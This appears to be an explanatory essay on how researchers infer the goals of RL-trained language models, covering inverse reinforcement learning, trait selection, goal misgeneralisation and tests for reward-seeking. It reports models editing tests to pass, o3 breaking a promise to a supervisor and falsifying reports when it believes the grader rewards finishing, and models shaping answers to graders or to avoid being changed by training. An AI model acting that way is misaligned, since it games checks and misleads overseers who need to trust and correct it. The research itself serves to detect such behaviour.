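In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people often mistake reward for what a trained system aims at. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations need not involve any idea of reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats a definition that uses one of Turner's examples. A robot might contain a pattern like "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". If grabbing rubbish earned reward, training would strengthen this pattern, even though the robot would be responding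 to the rubbish rather than to the reward.

Similarly, the vouchers the office worker's employer gave her for free lunches at B got her into the habit of eating there. A colleague who watched her visits change could have worked out that someone was paying for lunches at B, but not which café she liked.

Turner's argument shows that a trained model need not aim for reward, but it doesn't rule out that some models will. A model that works out what the grader rewards and produces it will score well on almost any task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training would favour this kind of reasoning over behaviour that earns reward without considering it. Whether a model comes to aim for reward therefore depends on the particular training run.

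### When the model itself is learning

A model can also learn within a single task, while its parameters stay fixed. Suppose a coding agent has to speed up a program. It tries three approaches, times each one and drops those that look slow. Its choices change because it can now see the earlier results. Here the model is the learner, and the bandit results described earlier may apply. An observer who saw only the order of its attempts could estimate how much better the agent judged one approach than another, if the observer knew its rule for dropping an approach.

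Nobody wrote that rule down, so he would have to estimate it, perhaps by giving the agent practice tasks with rewards he had set himself. He would also have few attempts to work from. But unlike the office worker's colleague, he can restart the agent from the same point thousands of times and count what it does next, so he doesn't need the batches or windows that Petriconi and colleagues used.

An observer watching an agent's attempts at a task may learn only the goal the user set. The observer learns more about the agent when it departs from that goal, for example by giving up on repairing a faulty program and editing the tests that the program fails. Even then, the observer learns about the aim the agent adopted in that task and can't assume that it has the same aim elsewhere.

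### Recovering the reward used in training

A language model picks its words at random, with probabilities that anyone running the model can read. This makes it a good subject for inverse reinforcement learning, because a settled agent's action probabilities show how much better one action is than another.

Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. If the training algorithm maximises the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, $\pi_0$, the best policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

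$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Take logarithms and subtract one answer from another, and the unknown constant for the prompt cancels:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_0(y'\mid x)}\right).$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues built a training method on this relation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

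Suppose the starting model gives one answer 20 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and the trained model gives them 40 and 5 per cent of the time. With $\lambda$ equal to 0.1, the first answer's reward must be higher than the second's by $0.1\log 4$, or 0.14. An observer who had only the trained model would see that the first answer was eight times as common as the second. If he attributed all of that to the reward, he would get $0.1\log 8$, or 0.21. He needs the starting model to know how much of the difference was there before training.

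This is an advantage of seeing a model before it has settled, but what he recovers is the grader's reward. He also has to assume that the training algorithm reached the best policy. If the developers stopped training early, the formula gives a reward function that would explain the resulting model, but they may have used a different reward function.

Joselowitz and colleagues had the same aim in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), which applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained to avoid toxic text. The rewards they inferred predicted human preferences fairly well, although different reward functions could explain the same model's behaviour. Work like this is most useful to outsiders, who don't know what a company trained its model to do. Developers might also learn from it that their grader was rewarding something they hadn't intended.

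### Why some traits spread

A grader usually scores only part of what a model does, so the model can change in ways that nobody chose. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines which pressures make some traits more common during training. Its framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, measures these pressures so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it on several training set-ups.

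*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology for a similar purpose. Let $z$ be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let $w$ be the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The *Price equation* splits the change in the average trait into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

The first term, *selection*, is positive if answers with more of the trait have become more likely. The second term, *transmission*, covers changes in the trait score of the same answer. For example, if the trait is a pattern of activity inside the model, the same sentence may produce more of it after training than before.

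Training can make a behaviour more common simply because it correlates with what the grader rewards. Suppose a model answers some arithmetic problems confidently and others hesitantly, and its confident answers are more often right. A grader that checks only the final number will make the confident tone more common. An observer who saw the model grow more confident might conclude that the grader rewarded confidence, or that the model had come to value it. The first conclusion would be wrong, and the observer would have little reason to believe the second.

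In one experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking* followed three traits, each a pattern of internal activity, while a model trained on school maths problems for 20 steps. At the start, one trait was more common in correct answers, one was less common, and one was unrelated to correctness. The researchers held the trait scores fixed so only selection could change the averages. Each trait's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved, but the size and course of the change varied. The correlation can change during training, which is one reason an observer can't simply extrapolate from the first few steps.

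How common a trait is at the start also matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) deals with GRPO, a training algorithm that scores several answers to each task and makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose that a behaviour appears in a share $q$ of the answers, and that answers with it score $g$ more than answers without it. Those with it are then above average by $(1-q)g$ and those without it are below average by $qg$. The algorithm changes the weight of each group in proportion to how often the group appears, so for some constant $c$,

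$$\Delta\log\frac{q}{1-q}\approx 2c\,g\,q(1-q).$$

If one behaviour rises from 20 to 25 per cent of answers, another that earns the same extra reward but starts at 1 per cent will rise to only about 1.02 per cent. An observer who compared the two changes without allowing for the starting rates would badly misjudge how much the grader rewarded each behaviour. Given those rates and $c$, the observer can solve the equation for $g$.

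The report fitted its learning constant to a single run and compared predicted with actual gains across 318 training runs. The model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its later behaviour, but some behaviours became far more or less common during training. Adding the reward advantage made the predictions more accurate.

Training can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates. If a model never acts from a certain motive during training, the record doesn't show how rewards would have affected that motive.

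### One behaviour, several goals

Even if we knew everything about which behaviours spread during training, and why, we still wouldn't know what the model is aiming at. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent became good at the game, but when they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

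Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. "Get the coin" and "run to the end" had led to the same actions and the same reward in every training level, so the agent's final behaviour there couldn't show which goal it had learned. A method based on gradient steps couldn't have distinguished them either, because the algorithm would have made the same adjustments whichever of the two the grader had rewarded.

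Moving the coin made it possible to tell the two goals apart, because they now required different actions. Closing the park showed in the same way whether the office worker went to B for the lunch or for the walk. The developers had known throughout that the reward was for the coin, and that would have led them to predict the wrong behaviour.

A model may do what its developers intend, or it may do whatever it believes the grader rewards (*reward-seeking*). Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

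Apollo Research's framework predicts that more varied training, with total computing held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose developers divide the same amount of training among 100 kinds of task instead of one. A trick that works on only one kind now gets about a hundredth of the practice, while a habit of guessing what the grader wants is useful in all of them. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, as long as the tasks are diverse enough. The boundary between the conditions where it wins and those where it loses is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold fall in its initial probability requires diversity to increase by a roughly constant factor.

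This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also the obvious fix for goal misgeneralisation. Putting the coin in different places would teach an agent to follow the coin, but it would not discourage a model that had correctly guessed that the grader was counting coins.

### Teaching a model opposite beliefs about its grader

To detect reward-seeking, an observer has to separate what the grader rewards from what anyone else wants, without alerting the model. The observer could tell the model in a prompt that the grader has unusual tastes, but capable models may recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

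In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further. They wrote thousands of documents, including invented news articles, academic papers and company memos, describing a world where the grader preferred one programming style and another party preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never showed an AI model following either preference, so the copies couldn't just imitate what they read.

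The measurement compares how often the two copies use a given style, $f$:

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f,\text{ other dislikes } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader dislikes } f,\text{ other likes } f).$$

A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and a positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

The test needs a second party with an opposing preference. In early tests, the researchers taught models about only one party's preference at a time and couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please. A model that had learned that European law required a certain style concluded that OpenAI's leadership must want it too. A model trying to please users might adopt the grader's style because it assumed users preferred it too.

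Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They used three programming style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. This produced 36 retrained copies of each version.

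On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more at later stages. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other parties, which counts against the idea that later versions simply paid more attention to the documents. The trend was strong on short programming problems and on a test that involved a promise, but weaker and less certain on a set of realistic programming exercises and on a test that mixed coding with moral dilemmas.

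The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and a leadership that insisted on honesty, and others described the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
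|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference rises from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, which Højmark and colleagues prefer because percentages can change little near 0 or 100. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

To test the method, the researchers trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other tests, it sometimes indicated that the user-pleasing copy favoured the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and this copy had learned its role less thoroughly than the others, so the result may reflect incomplete training rather than a flaw in the method. Redwood Research, an AI safety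 organisation, also supplied versions of two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in one style feature rose from 33 points in the original to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less fully.

### Is it the stage of training or the changed belief?

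Most of the evidence here comes from changing what the model believed. Before reading any of the documents, the late version of o3 already broke its promise at a rate close to the 87 per cent in the table. An observer could have watched this indefinitely without learning whether the model cared about finishing the task or about pleasing the grader. Once the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always kept its promise. The observer could have learned this from the late version alone.

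Comparing the stages of training shows where the tendency came from and rules out some errors. For example, if the invented documents happened to make the grader more believable than OpenAI's leadership, they would do so for every version of the model, so this couldn't explain why the gap grew.

The early version is a poor guide to what the late version pursues. Someone who tested only the early version would have found that the model's honesty depended little on the grader. Training seems to have changed what the model responds to, so the early record shows a preference forming, as it did for the two women who first saw a cheese at different prices.

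So far the evidence for a rising trend comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, its training may have been too different from o3's to produce one, or the method may have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just reflect a poor set-up. One failed replication is therefore weak evidence about o3, but it is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning generally has this effect.

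A positive result is also consistent with several motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high score on the present task, and argues that related motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or only because a poor score would lead developers to change it. Models with either motive would follow the grader in Højmark and colleagues' tests. They would behave differently if they came to believe that their scores no longer had any effect on them, so telling them apart would require a test that changes that belief too.

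### Models that know they are in training

A model that prefers not to be changed has a reason to behave differently during training. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that one model sometimes reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models. This weakens any inference from early behaviour, because a model might choose an answer for its effect on the training algorithm rather than give the answer it otherwise would. Similarly, a factory manager facing the ratchet effect holds back output in the first year to avoid being set higher targets later.

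Even without long-range plans, a model may choose its early answers to suit a grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from early in its training speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's writing had mentioned grading. An observer who relied on the model's written reasoning to rule out calculated answers would have missed these cases.

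The training record is still useful for checking when a tendency appeared. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the grader gap throughout a run, since developers might learn from a sudden rise that their grader was rewarding something the model took to be unintended. They haven't yet shown that this works in practice. The method also depends on the model accepting the invented documents as true, and a model capable enough to notice that someone had altered its beliefs might hide how it would otherwise have behaved.
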